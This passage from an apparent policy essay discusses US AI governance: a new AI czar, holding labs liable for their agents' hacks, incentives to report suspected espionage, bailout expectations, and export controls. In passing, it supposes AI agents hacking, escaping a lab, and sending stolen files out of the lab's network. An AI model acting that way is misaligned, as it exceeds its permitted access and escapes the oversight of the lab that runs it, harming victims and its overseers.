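Trump created the Force to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", according to NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). Clayton also wants the companies responsible for that lead to answer for their agents' hacks. These aims partly support each other. Better records of who used which system can help a lab catch a spy and trace an escaped agent. Strict limits on outgoing data make it harder for anyone to copy a model's weights and for an agent to send stolen files out of the lab.

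Clayton needs labs to tell the government quickly about suspected espionage, but a lab may hesitate if the same records could help the FTC or a victim build a case against it. If a lab finds strange traffic on its network and cannot tell whether a foreign spy or its own AI agent caused it, its security staff would want to call the FBI at once, but its lawyers might want to find out more first. Congress could protect the report itself from use in a lawsuit while leaving victims free to prove their case with other evidence.

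If a court ordered a leading lab to pay more than it could afford, an administration that saw the lab as essential to beating China would be tempted to rescue it or ask Congress to limit the damages. Bessent has ruled out a liability shield, but the administration may change its position after a disaster. If managers thought there was an even chance of a rescue, the firm in the worked example would expect to pay $1 billion a year instead of $2 billion, and would have still less reason to buy the safeguard.

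As a lab becomes more important to national security, the threat to let it fail becomes less believable. The government could keep that threat credible by planning for a failure, as bank regulators do, so that the lab's owners would lose their money while its engineers and models moved to a new company. The government could also slow down rival countries instead of rushing its own labs. Amodei favors tighter controls on chip exports partly for this reason, and Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions.
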